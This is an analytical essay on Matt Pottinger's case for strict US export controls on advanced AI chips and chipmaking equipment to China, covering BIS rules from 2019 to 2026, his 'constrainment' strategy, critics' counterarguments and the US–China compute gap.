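# Matt Pottinger's Case for Strict Chip Export Controls on China

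## Who Pottinger is and what the chip controls do

Matt Pottinger is a former American journalist and White House official who argues that the United States and its allies should keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. AI chips are processors used to train and run large AI models. He defends the use of export controls, which forbid companies to send certain items abroad or require them to get a government licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Between 2019 and 2023, BIS moved from restricting individual Chinese companies to restricting whole classes of chips and machines for all of China. In January 2026, it reopened part of the trade over Pottinger's objections.

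Pottinger reported from China for Reuters and the Wall Street Journal in the late 1990s and early 2000s. He then joined the US Marines and served three combat deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2007 and 2010. According to FDD's *Matt Pottinger* page, he later founded a consultancy on risk in Asia and ran Asia research at a New York investment fund. He then spent four years on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, first as senior director for Asia and from 2019 to 2021 as deputy national security adviser. He told PBS (2024) that he resigned over the events at the Capitol in January 2021. At a hearing in January 2024, Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called him "the architect of the Trump Administration's China policy" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money Into China's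 Military Might*, 2024).

Pottinger now chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, and is a visiting fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. He has also been chief executive of Garnaut Global. The firm researches China for asset managers and corporate clients, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Matt Pottinger* page. At the 2024 hearing, he said he represented no company and had no financial interest in the bills before the committee.

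### Who makes AI chips

Most companies that design AI chips rely on other companies to manufacture them, and those manufacturers buy their machines from others. Two American firms, Nvidia and AMD, design the leading chips. Factories in Taiwan, above all TSMC's, produce them, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. The machines come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, described this "privileged access" to chips as America's "ace card" in AI. Access to chips directly affects compute, the total processing power available for AI, which is roughly the number of chips times the performance of each.

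The arrangement lets US officials stop supply at several points. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mapped them in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). Engineers design advanced chips with specialised software, and its three leading suppliers are headquartered in the United States. Every advanced chip factory also needs some US equipment, which requires spare parts and visits from the supplier's engineers long after the sale. A factory that loses this support may have to slow or halt production.

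US rules also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for an item made abroad if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory that fills a prohibited Chinese order therefore risks losing access to US machines.

Nvidia's position in 2022 added to the leverage. CSIS cited an estimate that the company had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, partly because programmers had built their work on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running many calculations at once. But the leverage is limited because the strictest version of the policy also depends on other governments. Some of the most important machines are Dutch or Japanese, including the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon.

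### Huawei

During the Cold War, the United States and its partners ran a joint regime, CoCom, to deny advanced military technology to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes the current controls as a return to this kind of policy, which began when the first Trump administration restricted specific Chinese firms.

The main target was Huawei, the telecommunications and chip design company. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the BIS Entity List. Companies need a licence to send listed items to the foreign organisations named there. In 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to stop factories outside the United States from making advanced chips for Huawei with American tools. According to CSIS, this forced HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, out of the market for several years.

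Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser for most of this period, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2024 that the measures "bought time" and slowed Huawei down, but that the company got around them through newly established firms and equipment that sellers had not meant for it. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official who testified beside him, said that a list of named companies encourages people to set up front companies, and that this was why the next administration wrote rules for China as a whole.

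In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. The centres kept building supercomputers with Xeon chips, which they obtained through shell companies.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

The Biden administration's rules covered AI chips, the machines for making advanced chips, and Americans' work in Chinese chip production. According to CSIS, BIS required a licence for any AI chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition restricted the rule to chips that data centres link by the thousand to train large models, and excluded games console processors. BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them, so the requirement worked as a ban.

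The ban applied to every buyer in China, including American companies with data centres there. It was this broad because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. US officials had concluded that supplying China's commercial sector meant supplying its military too.

The thresholds for chipmaking equipment depended on the generation of chip a machine could produce. Generations are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. The rules covered machines that could make processors at roughly 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory at 18 nanometres and below, or storage memory with 128 or more layers. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had only just reached mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel. Factories that already made chips beyond the thresholds lost access to a wider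 range of tools, including older ones. BIS also restricted components Chinese firms would need to build their own machines, and it barred factories outside China from producing high-end AI chips to Chinese designs.

The controls also required "US persons", a term that covers green card holders as well as citizens, to obtain a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that companies had to suspend some activities in China immediately.

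The controls soon affected Chinese manufacturers. In CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), William Reinsch, Matthew Schleich and Thibault Denamiel report that SMIC's co-chief executive said difficulty in getting "bottleneck equipment" had stalled the company's expansion, and that the memory maker YMTC began laying off a tenth of its staff. Chinese firms had bought far more machines than demand required before the rules arrived, which reduced the effect by an unknown amount. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict equipment too, although an analysis in War on the Rocks notes that they never matched every part of the American rules.

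In *Xi Jinping in His Own Words*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Pottinger, Johnson and Feith (2022) wrote that the administration's steps against China's ambitions in chip manufacturing "mark an important evolution in U.S. strategy", and urged Congress and US allies to enact similar measures quickly. In February 2023, Pottinger (2023) told the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that the October controls on chipmaking equipment were "useful steps" towards "constrainment", his word for using economic interdependence to limit Beijing's ambitions. He said that the limits on equipment and on skilled American labour were the most important parts of the rules, and that the rules would succeed only if they were diligently enforced.

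Both statements concern China's ability to manufacture chips. Pottinger does not praise the ban on selling China finished AI chips in either one, though he defended that part of the policy most forcefully three years later.

### The update of October 2023

Nvidia found the first large gap in the controls within weeks. A chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data, so Nvidia kept the power and slowed the data exchange in the A800 and later the H800, versions of its leading chips for the Chinese market. Both could still do demanding AI work, and the A800 sold very well in China.

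Other buyers gained access to the forbidden chips. Reinsch and colleagues at CSIS described purchases through intermediary companies, smuggling, and remote access, which means renting the use of chips in a data centre. They estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China.

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about data exchange, so a slow connection no longer exempted a chip. It also adopted a score called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The new threshold was 4,800, the score of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which left the limit on raw power about where it had been. BIS added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not assemble the same power from smaller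 chips. A chip scoring only 1,600 now fell under the strictest controls if its density reached 5.92. Sellers had to notify the government before exporting some weaker chips in a "gray zone".

The update also closed geographic gaps. The chip controls now applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, and BIS extended licence requirements to more than 40 other countries through which chips might travel. Emily Benson, in CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023), counted several dozen additions to the list of restricted equipment, most of them for making processors below 16 nanometres. BIS also put 13 more organisations on the Entity List, including units of the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. The Chinese government protested vigorously, as the Associated Press reported in *China protests Biden's 'improper' new chip controls* (2023).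 America's chip industry association also objected, warning that broad controls imposed without allies would push foreign customers to other suppliers.

Chinese firms could still get remote access to chips by renting computing power abroad. BIS said it was concerned about this, but asked for public comment instead of writing a rule.

No direct comment by Pottinger on this update has been found. In written testimony three months later, Pottinger (2024) cited Biren's presence on the Entity List as evidence that the company may have military ties, and complained that Chinese firms commonly evade US controls through shell companies and subsidiaries. Those remarks are consistent with the update's purpose, but he made them in an argument about American investment in China and did not assess the new chip thresholds. His support for the 2023 rules is known only from general statements, mainly one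 from January 2026 in which he credited Trump with "groundbreaking export controls in his first term that the Biden administration expanded".

Pottinger approved of the controls but not of Biden's China policy as a whole. In June 2024 he told a conference that "managing a competition" with China resembled the failed détente of the 1970s and that the United States should pursue victory, according to The Washington Times (2024).

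### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia responded to the 2023 thresholds with another chip for China, the H20, which scores just under 2,400. In April 2025 the second Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell even the H20 there, which halted sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

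On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score and more than three times the 2023 threshold. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

BIS issued the rule that put this into effect on 13 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory can move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials may still refuse any application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets these main conditions for the easier review:

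- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received a million units, Chinese customers may receive up to 500,000.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' performance before export. It may test a sample from each batch.
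- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- The sale must not breach the existing bans on military uses and on listed organisations.

Much of this depends on what the exporter certifies, although BIS says it will routinely check. The easier review covers only shipments from the United States. Re-exports from other countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on their way to a Chinese buyer. The presumption also still applies to Chinese companies' data centres outside China.

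In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for the bureau, defended the change, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Pottinger testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee the day after BIS issued the rule. He called the attempt to attach conditions "a valiant effort, but not nearly enough". He asked Congress to reverse the policy, arguing that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces and AI companies.

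## Constrainment: keeping China dependent on imported chips

Before Pottinger argued against selling AI chips to China, he argued that China should keep buying foreign chips, because a country that relies on imports has more to lose from a war. He calls the wider policy "constrainment" and set it out in the November 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with Matthew Johnson, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, and David Feith, a former State Department official. He repeated much of it to the House select committee three months later.

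Pottinger and colleagues argue that in a contest between China and the democracies, "whichever side depends least on the other will have the advantage". Constrainment means shifting what they call the "balance of dependence" so that the United States relies less on China for essentials while China continues to need what the United States and its allies sell. The policy is meant to make China's leaders lose confidence that war can achieve their aims and give up hope of gaining enough economic leverage to coerce other countries.

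Beyond chips, the essay recommends strengthening the dollar's position as the world's reserve currency, reducing American reliance on Chinese batteries and solar panels, and banning TikTok.

They concede that constrainment "bears a family resemblance" to containment, the American strategy against the Soviet Union. Unlike containment, constrainment takes the existing trade with China as given and tries to tilt it in America's favour. Full decoupling would end that trade and give up the leverage it provides, since a government cannot threaten to withhold goods it no longer sells. Pottinger told the select committee that China had to import hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, "a dependence that Washington should work to sustain".

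### The comparison with OPEC

Pottinger believes Xi Jinping, China's leader, is pursuing the same strategy against other countries. In a 2020 speech, Xi called for tightening "international production chains' dependence on China" so that foreigners would not dare to cut off its supplies. Xi presents this as defence. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, his chapter of *Silicon Triangle* (2023), a report by a Hoover Institution and Asia Society working group, Pottinger argues that Beijing also uses such dependence offensively. It has restricted trade with Australia, Norway, South Korea and others to make them change their laws or policies.

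Chips are essential to this plan because so many other products depend on them. In its 2014 guidelines, the Chinese government called for domestic factories to meet 70 percent of the country's chip demand by 2025 and for the industry to lead the world by 2030.

Pottinger and colleagues think Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in 2022 partly because he believed western Europe relied too heavily on Russian energy to resist him. They argue that Xi wants similar leverage through chips.

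In the chapter, Pottinger compares chips to oil. He writes that the United States should try "to prevent China from becoming OPEC", the group of oil-exporting states, rather than cut off China's oil. In 1973 OPEC's Arab members stopped selling oil to the United States in retaliation for its support of Israel. A China that made most of the world's chips could likewise stop selling them to any democracy. As the one exception to letting chips flow into China, Pottinger says the United States should do what it can to keep them out of hypersonic missiles, supercomputers, and other advanced military and surveillance systems.

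Chip factories depend on American and allied machines, so the October 2022 limits on equipment can affect whether China becomes a dominant chip producer. Oil importers, by contrast, cannot change the geology that gives exporters their power.

### Taiwan

The argument about war is mainly about Taiwan. Pottinger writes that an attack would be "an act of optimism by Xi Jinping". Xi would have to believe that he could gain more from war than from peace, and that China could withstand the losses. These would include access to Western goods, including chips. Losing chip imports would be a severe shock if China still bought most of its chips abroad, but much less so if it had built its own supply. Peacetime controls on chipmaking equipment therefore increase the harm China would suffer in a future war.

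This differs from the "silicon shield", a popular idea in Taiwan that the island's chip factories protect it because their destruction would hurt China as much as anyone. Pottinger doubts that Beijing fears their destruction. Some nationalist commentators in China even see the factories as a prize, but he argues that an occupier could get little out of them without their Taiwanese staff, daily support from American and Japanese suppliers, and the trust of the companies that send in their designs.

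Pottinger says chips are unlikely to be a primary factor in Beijing's decision, and he treats military strength as the core of deterrence. He cites no evidence that fear of losing chip imports has yet restrained Xi.

Taiwan's factories could also give Beijing a reason to attack. According to Medill on the Hill, Pottinger said at the January 2026 hearing that annexing Taiwan would give China "a kill switch to overtake U.S. technology". This is compatible with his earlier point, because Beijing could deny the factories' output to the United States without running them. But China would lose less by stopping the factories if it could buy less from them.

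### The jet-engine strategy

The introduction to the 2023 chapter calls controls on "tools and subsystems rather than the final product" a "jet-engine strategy". The comparison is presumably with aircraft makers that can assemble their own planes but must import the engines.

Pottinger writes most about the parts Chinese companies use to build their own chipmaking machines. These companies were buying power supplies, vacuum systems, magnets and other parts from American, European, Japanese and South Korean firms. The largest, NAURA, had sales of $1.2 billion in 2021 and had been growing by 53 percent a year. Each sale of parts made commercial sense for the supplier, often a small or medium-sized business. But Pottinger argues that together these sales helped China absorb foreign technology and then drive its makers out of the market, as it had done in high-speed rail and telecommunications.

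The strategy covers older chips too. Pottinger wants the United States and its allies to extend the October 2022 limits to equipment for making processors between 16 and 28 nanometres. He also wants the Netherlands to stop its manufacturer ASML from selling China the deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines that print such chips. As a milder alternative, the Dutch could give priority to buyers outside China.

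His reason is that 28-nanometre and older chips still run cars, consumer electronics and America's most advanced weapons. Subsidised Chinese factories could flood the market with cheap chips, push other manufacturers out, and leave the United States dependent on Chinese supply. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, gives a technical reason for the same policy. The DUV machines that make 28-nanometre chips can also make 7-nanometre ones, so a factory can buy them for older chips and then use them for advanced ones.

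Pottinger's other recommendations in the chapter are mostly about allies and supply chains:

- Hold the talks with the Netherlands and Japan at the level of national security advisers, and form a larger group on chip supply with countries such as South Korea, Germany, Taiwan and India.
- Extend the blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies and to China's machine tool makers.
- Encourage companies to move the production of circuit boards and the packaging of chips to Southeast Asia, India and Mexico.
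- Widen the ban on US government purchases of products containing certain Chinese chips, so that it also covers services and critical infrastructure.
- Encourage TSMC to spread its factories beyond China and Taiwan, and South Korean firms to move production out of China.
- Test the European Union's seriousness by asking it to join the controls.

He hoped that cooperation on chips would grow into a new CoCom that excluded Russia, which belongs to the arrangement that replaced the original.

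Pottinger acknowledges that the strategy could seriously hurt American and allied companies and even slow the progress of chip technology worldwide. A New York Fed study of April 2024, cited in an Asia Society analysis, later found that the controls had imposed significant costs on the American firms whose technology they were meant to protect. Pottinger also accepts that export controls "tend to delay, rather than deny". He weighs these drawbacks against the harms of a war with China, which are potentially unlimited. That comparison can justify almost any expense unless someone estimates how much the controls reduce the chance of war, and Pottinger offers no estimate.

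### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics say the controls bring about the outcome Pottinger wants to prevent. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that if China cannot buy American AI chips, it will develop its own more effectively, which will eventually weaken America's lead. This could happen if the Chinese government spends more on its chip industry, or if Chinese customers who would have bought from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead.

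Pottinger replies that Beijing had already made its choice. In his January 2026 testimony, he said the government had put an estimated $145 billion into the chip industry since 2014 and had set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025. He said China had "already spent" at least four times what Congress provided for American chipmaking in the CHIPS Act of 2022.

The second figure is less certain than he made it sound, because Bloomberg's *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025) describes proposals still under discussion, ranging from $28 billion to $70 billion. Without that money, $145 billion is a little under three times the roughly $52 billion in the CHIPS Act. His total was also higher in 2023 than in 2026. In 2023 he added $160 billion that China had reportedly earmarked by 2017 to about $150 billion in planned support.

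Beijing was committed to self-reliance in chips before the American controls, which supports Pottinger's case, but the controls probably made it spend more. China's main state chip fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, according to Fortune (2024). It raised 204.1 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, as the controls tightened. The plan behind Pottinger's 2023 figure of $150 billion was partly a response to the controls. *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms*, a Reuters report in the Business Standard, says the plan was meant to make China self-sufficient and counter American moves to slow it down.

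Pottinger is content for China to spend heavily on its own chip industry. He compares the situation to "Star Wars", President Reagan's missile defence programme of the 1980s, which he says rattled the Soviet Union even at the research stage. If China's rulers want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars "only to stay in second place", Pottinger told the committee, "they should be our guest". The comparison works only if China stays in second place. The spending may be inefficient, but it leaves China with chip factories and trained engineers.

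Oren Cass, an economist who testified beside him, answered the objection more directly. He said that even if Huawei could make a couple of hundred thousand chips a year that matched some American ones, the United States could produce millions.

Some evidence supports the second part of the objection, about customers. In December 2025 Bernstein Research predicted that Huawei would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026 while Nvidia's share fell from 39 percent to 8 percent, according to ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026). Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times expected a long halt in Nvidia's shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026). One of them also named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck, and Pottinger's strategy targets this bottleneck.

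### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales also say they want to keep China dependent on American technology. In July 2025, when the Trump administration reopened sales of the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Quartz reported. The dependence comes mostly from the effort programmers would need to switch away from Nvidia's CUDA software. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees some merit in this argument but rejects it as a reason to sell the chips (CNAS 2025).

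Two other advocates emphasized Huawei. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued that the H20 would let the United States "deprive Huawei" of market share, according to Wccftech. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also argued that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

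Pottinger calls it "pure fantasy" to think that Beijing would abandon its investment and accept dependence on American chips. His main evidence is a statement by Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who told Chinese state media in January 2026 that imports would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently and that their purpose was "to catch up better". Pottinger treats this as authoritative because the association's charter commits it to uphold Xi Jinping's ideology.

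The quotation is fair, but Wei was less hostile to imports than it suggests. According to Wallstreetcn's *Wei Shaojun from the China Semiconductor Industry Association talks about NVIDIA H200* (2026), he welcomed trade that met both countries' rules and said American chips could relieve shortages in research and healthcare. Trivium China's *Semiconductor industry veteran supports H200 chip imports* (2026) presents the interview as support for buying the H200. Asia Times notes that Wei is influential but not a government official.

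Beijing's conduct is better evidence for Pottinger's view. It tightened limits on H20 purchases after Lutnick's remark, which Chinese officials found insulting, according to TechRadar. In January 2026 it reportedly asked some companies to stop ordering the H200, although Chinese firms had ordered more than two million. Lutnick said that spring that Nvidia had not sold a single one to China (Trivium China, 2026). Beijing has also drafted plans for a $295 billion network of data centres that would use at least 80 percent domestic technology, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

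Nvidia did go on to sell China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, but then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Chinese companies evidently want American chips, and their government decides how many they may buy.

This answers Lutnick better than it answers Sacks and Huang. Sacks and Huang need only show that each Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei, even if Beijing keeps pursuing self-reliance. Wei's statement has no bearing on whether it does.

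### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Pottinger wrote that the idea "isn't so much to cut off the flow of chips to China". In 2026 he asked Congress to stop the flow of advanced AI chips, and he did not use the word "constrainment" in his written testimony.

Most of the conflict disappears if Pottinger's earlier argument is about ordinary chips. Most of the chips China imports go into products such as phones and computers, and selling them does not help China overtake the United States. AI chips are the building blocks of supercomputers, which he had already excluded in 2023. In the same chapter, he wrote that American officials should assume Beijing will break promises about how buyers use chips whenever it can, and on that assumption a sale to a Chinese internet company is no safer than a sale to the army.

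In both years, Pottinger asked for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and for allies to match them. These limits also explain how he can want China to be dependent and still dismiss the addiction argument. Lutnick hoped to weaken China's wish to make its own chips, but Pottinger assumes that nothing will weaken it and tries to limit China's ability to make them.

Neither text gives a level of performance at which an ordinary chip becomes too dangerous to sell, and Pottinger does not say why dependence is useful leverage for one kind of chip and useless for the other. In August 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which Pottinger had addressed in 2023, proposed a compromise in a letter to Lutnick. The United States would sell China AI chips only slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, and would hold China's total compute to 10 percent of America's.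 This would extend China's dependence while limiting what it could do with the chips. Pottinger's 2026 testimony does not discuss such a plan.

He also changed how he talks about Chinese subsidies. In 2023 he warned that they might make China the OPEC of chips, but in 2026 he called them a waste of money that Washington should welcome. Both can be true only if the controls on equipment work. If they do, Huawei cannot expand far however much money it receives, and the United States loses little by refusing to sell chips to China. If Chinese factories get the machines anyway, that refusal gives Huawei a captive market where it could become the dominant supplier Pottinger warned about.

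## The military and strategic case against selling AI chips

Pottinger's argument about dependence does not fully explain why the United States should refuse to sell China AI chips. He gives his main reasons in two other texts. In January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage*, a Wall Street Journal article, urged the incoming administration to keep and tighten the controls. A year later, Pottinger argued against H200 sales before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Between them, the two texts rest on three premises:

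- AI will decide which countries lead the world militarily and economically.
- Chips sold to Chinese companies will also serve China's armed forces.
- A shortage of compute is the main thing that stops China from overtaking the United States in AI.

Dario Amodei is chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and stands to gain if they have fewer chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the China research firm Rhodium Group, says Anthropic also supports controls because it wants to limit the speed of AI development, and the United States could safely slow down only if China did too. Both motives are reasons to look for evidence from other sources, though neither makes the argument wrong.

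### AI and national power

Amodei and Pottinger predict that by 2027 the best AI systems will probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Such systems would complete work that takes people months or years, such as designing weapons or curing diseases, and the first countries to build them would gain a strategic advantage. They think the four years from 2025 matter most because "AI gains will likely compound on one another". If better AI speeds up the development of its successors, a small early lead can grow.

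In his 2026 testimony, Pottinger compared H200 sales to selling China the propulsion systems of American nuclear submarines or a prototype of the F-47 fighter. He said the chips would help China with nuclear weapons, intelligence and surveillance, cyber warfare, autonomous drones and vehicles, electronic warfare, precision strikes, biowarfare, command networks, space warfare, and simulations for training and planning. He gave no evidence for any of these uses in that testimony, though his 2024 testimony included reported cases related to nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, military command and surveillance. Neither testimony includes evidence for biowarfare, electronic warfare or space warfare.

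Pottinger also said the H200 would help subsidised Chinese companies take customers from their American rivals, which have invested or plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) objects that the case for strict controls depends on the near arrival of superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people at all mental tasks. If superintelligence is close and only the best chips can produce it, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent lead. If it is not close, the controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and make room for Chinese ones. Brookings argued in February 2026 that progress had plateaued, citing modest benchmark gains and leading models that users could hardly tell apart.

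Newer results have superseded that evidence. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026. It now doubles about every 3.6 months.

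METR also studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. This directly supports the idea that gains compound, but the evidence comes from Amodei's company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

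The end of the plateau does not prove that superintelligence is near, because twenty-seven hours is still far from the months or years in the 2025 article. Models also remain weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

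Part of the Brookings objection therefore still holds. If AI improves quickly but without a sudden leap, China will reach each new capability some months after the United States, and the American lead will never become permanent. Export controls would then bring a smaller benefit, so the lost chip sales would matter more. This weakens the argument about compounding more than the military argument, because an army can use AI for surveillance or planning long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

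### From civilian buyers to the army

Most buyers of AI chips are civilian companies, so the comparison with submarines and fighters works only if their chips also help the army. Pottinger thinks they do, because of China's policy of military-civil fusion. In his January 2024 testimony, he said the state can enforce this policy through the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and through Communist Party cells that watch and influence decisions inside nominally private companies.

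The cases he gave vary in strength:

- **Sugon**, a computer maker, contributed to simulations of nuclear weapons and tests of hypersonic glide vehicles, according to a 2019 Washington Post report that he cites. This is his clearest case of a company whose computing work served the armed forces.
- **4Paradigm**, an AI company, reportedly sold the army software for "battalion command decision-making". This is also a reported military use, but of software.
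- **Biren**'s place on the Entity List reflects only its technology's *potential* ties to advanced weapons and surveillance, and does not document any military use.

None of these cases shows the army using an American AI chip. Military supercomputer centres obtained Intel processors through shell companies, which is better evidence that the armed forces want American chips, but it does not show what happens to chips that civilian buyers acquire legally.

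Pottinger made the military argument again in July 2025, when he was one of 20 people who signed a letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to stop sales of the H20. The letter was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025). The other signatories included Feith, his co-author on constrainment, and Cass, who later testified beside him. They wrote that they "fully expect" China's army to use the H20 and the AI models that run on it. As their main evidence, they attributed to the State Department a statement that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. They cited a Reuters report of an American official's remarks and gave no details of the support.

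The letter also makes two arguments that do not depend on military use of the chips. The first is that the H20, despite its limited processing power, is very good at inference, or running a trained model. The signatories said it beat even the banned H100 at this, and that inference had driven the recent gains in reasoning models. They also said AI chips were scarce. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which use many of the same components and production facilities as the Blackwell chips American companies were waiting for. The 2026 rule on the H200 is meant to address this second concern by forbidding exports that delay American orders.

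On the day Pottinger testified against the H200 sales, the White House defended them at a separate hearing, before the House Science Committee. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and stressed that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips would stay off limits, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. He said the cap on volume meant the government was not "opening the floodgates", and that Chinese companies could not put H200s in data centres abroad. When a congressman asked about nuclear weapon design and military logistics, he replied: "The Chinese already have access to chips that can work on all these."

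Kratsios did not deny that China's army might use the chips, but in effect he argued that the H200 would add little. That is plausible for tasks that need few chips, since the army can probably get a few thousand processors whatever Washington decides. Legal sales matter more for work that takes hundreds of thousands of chips, such as training the largest models. The military argument against the H200 therefore depends heavily on how short of compute China is.

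### The compute gap

In his 2026 testimony, Pottinger accepted that China has brilliant engineers, plenty of data, subsidised electricity and clever applications. He called its lack of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States.

Pottinger supported this with remarks by Chinese developers at a meeting at Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that, because of the compute gap, there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said "the main bottleneck is production capacity". Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap with the United States might be widening, although the words Pottinger quotes do not mention compute. These developers know the shortage at first hand, but some may also have wanted Beijing to let them import more chips, which would give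 them a reason to stress it.

Pottinger's Democratic counterpart, Jon Finer, agreed with him. Finer, who was principal deputy national security adviser under Biden, told the same hearing that the lead in compute was America's "most important remaining advantage in the AI race" (*Written Statement of Jon Finer*, 2026).

Pottinger relied on *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by the former US official Chris McGuire, for the size of the gap between American and Chinese chips. McGuire compared the performance figures in Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. He found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the machines it would need to make much denser chips. Huawei's plans for 2026 included chips with less processing power than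 its best existing chip.

The gap in total compute is larger still, because Huawei also makes fewer chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, worked out the difference for the research group Epoch AI:

1. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, so Huawei makes one-quarter as many.
2. Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about one-seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300.
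3. One-quarter times one-seventh is one twenty-eighth.

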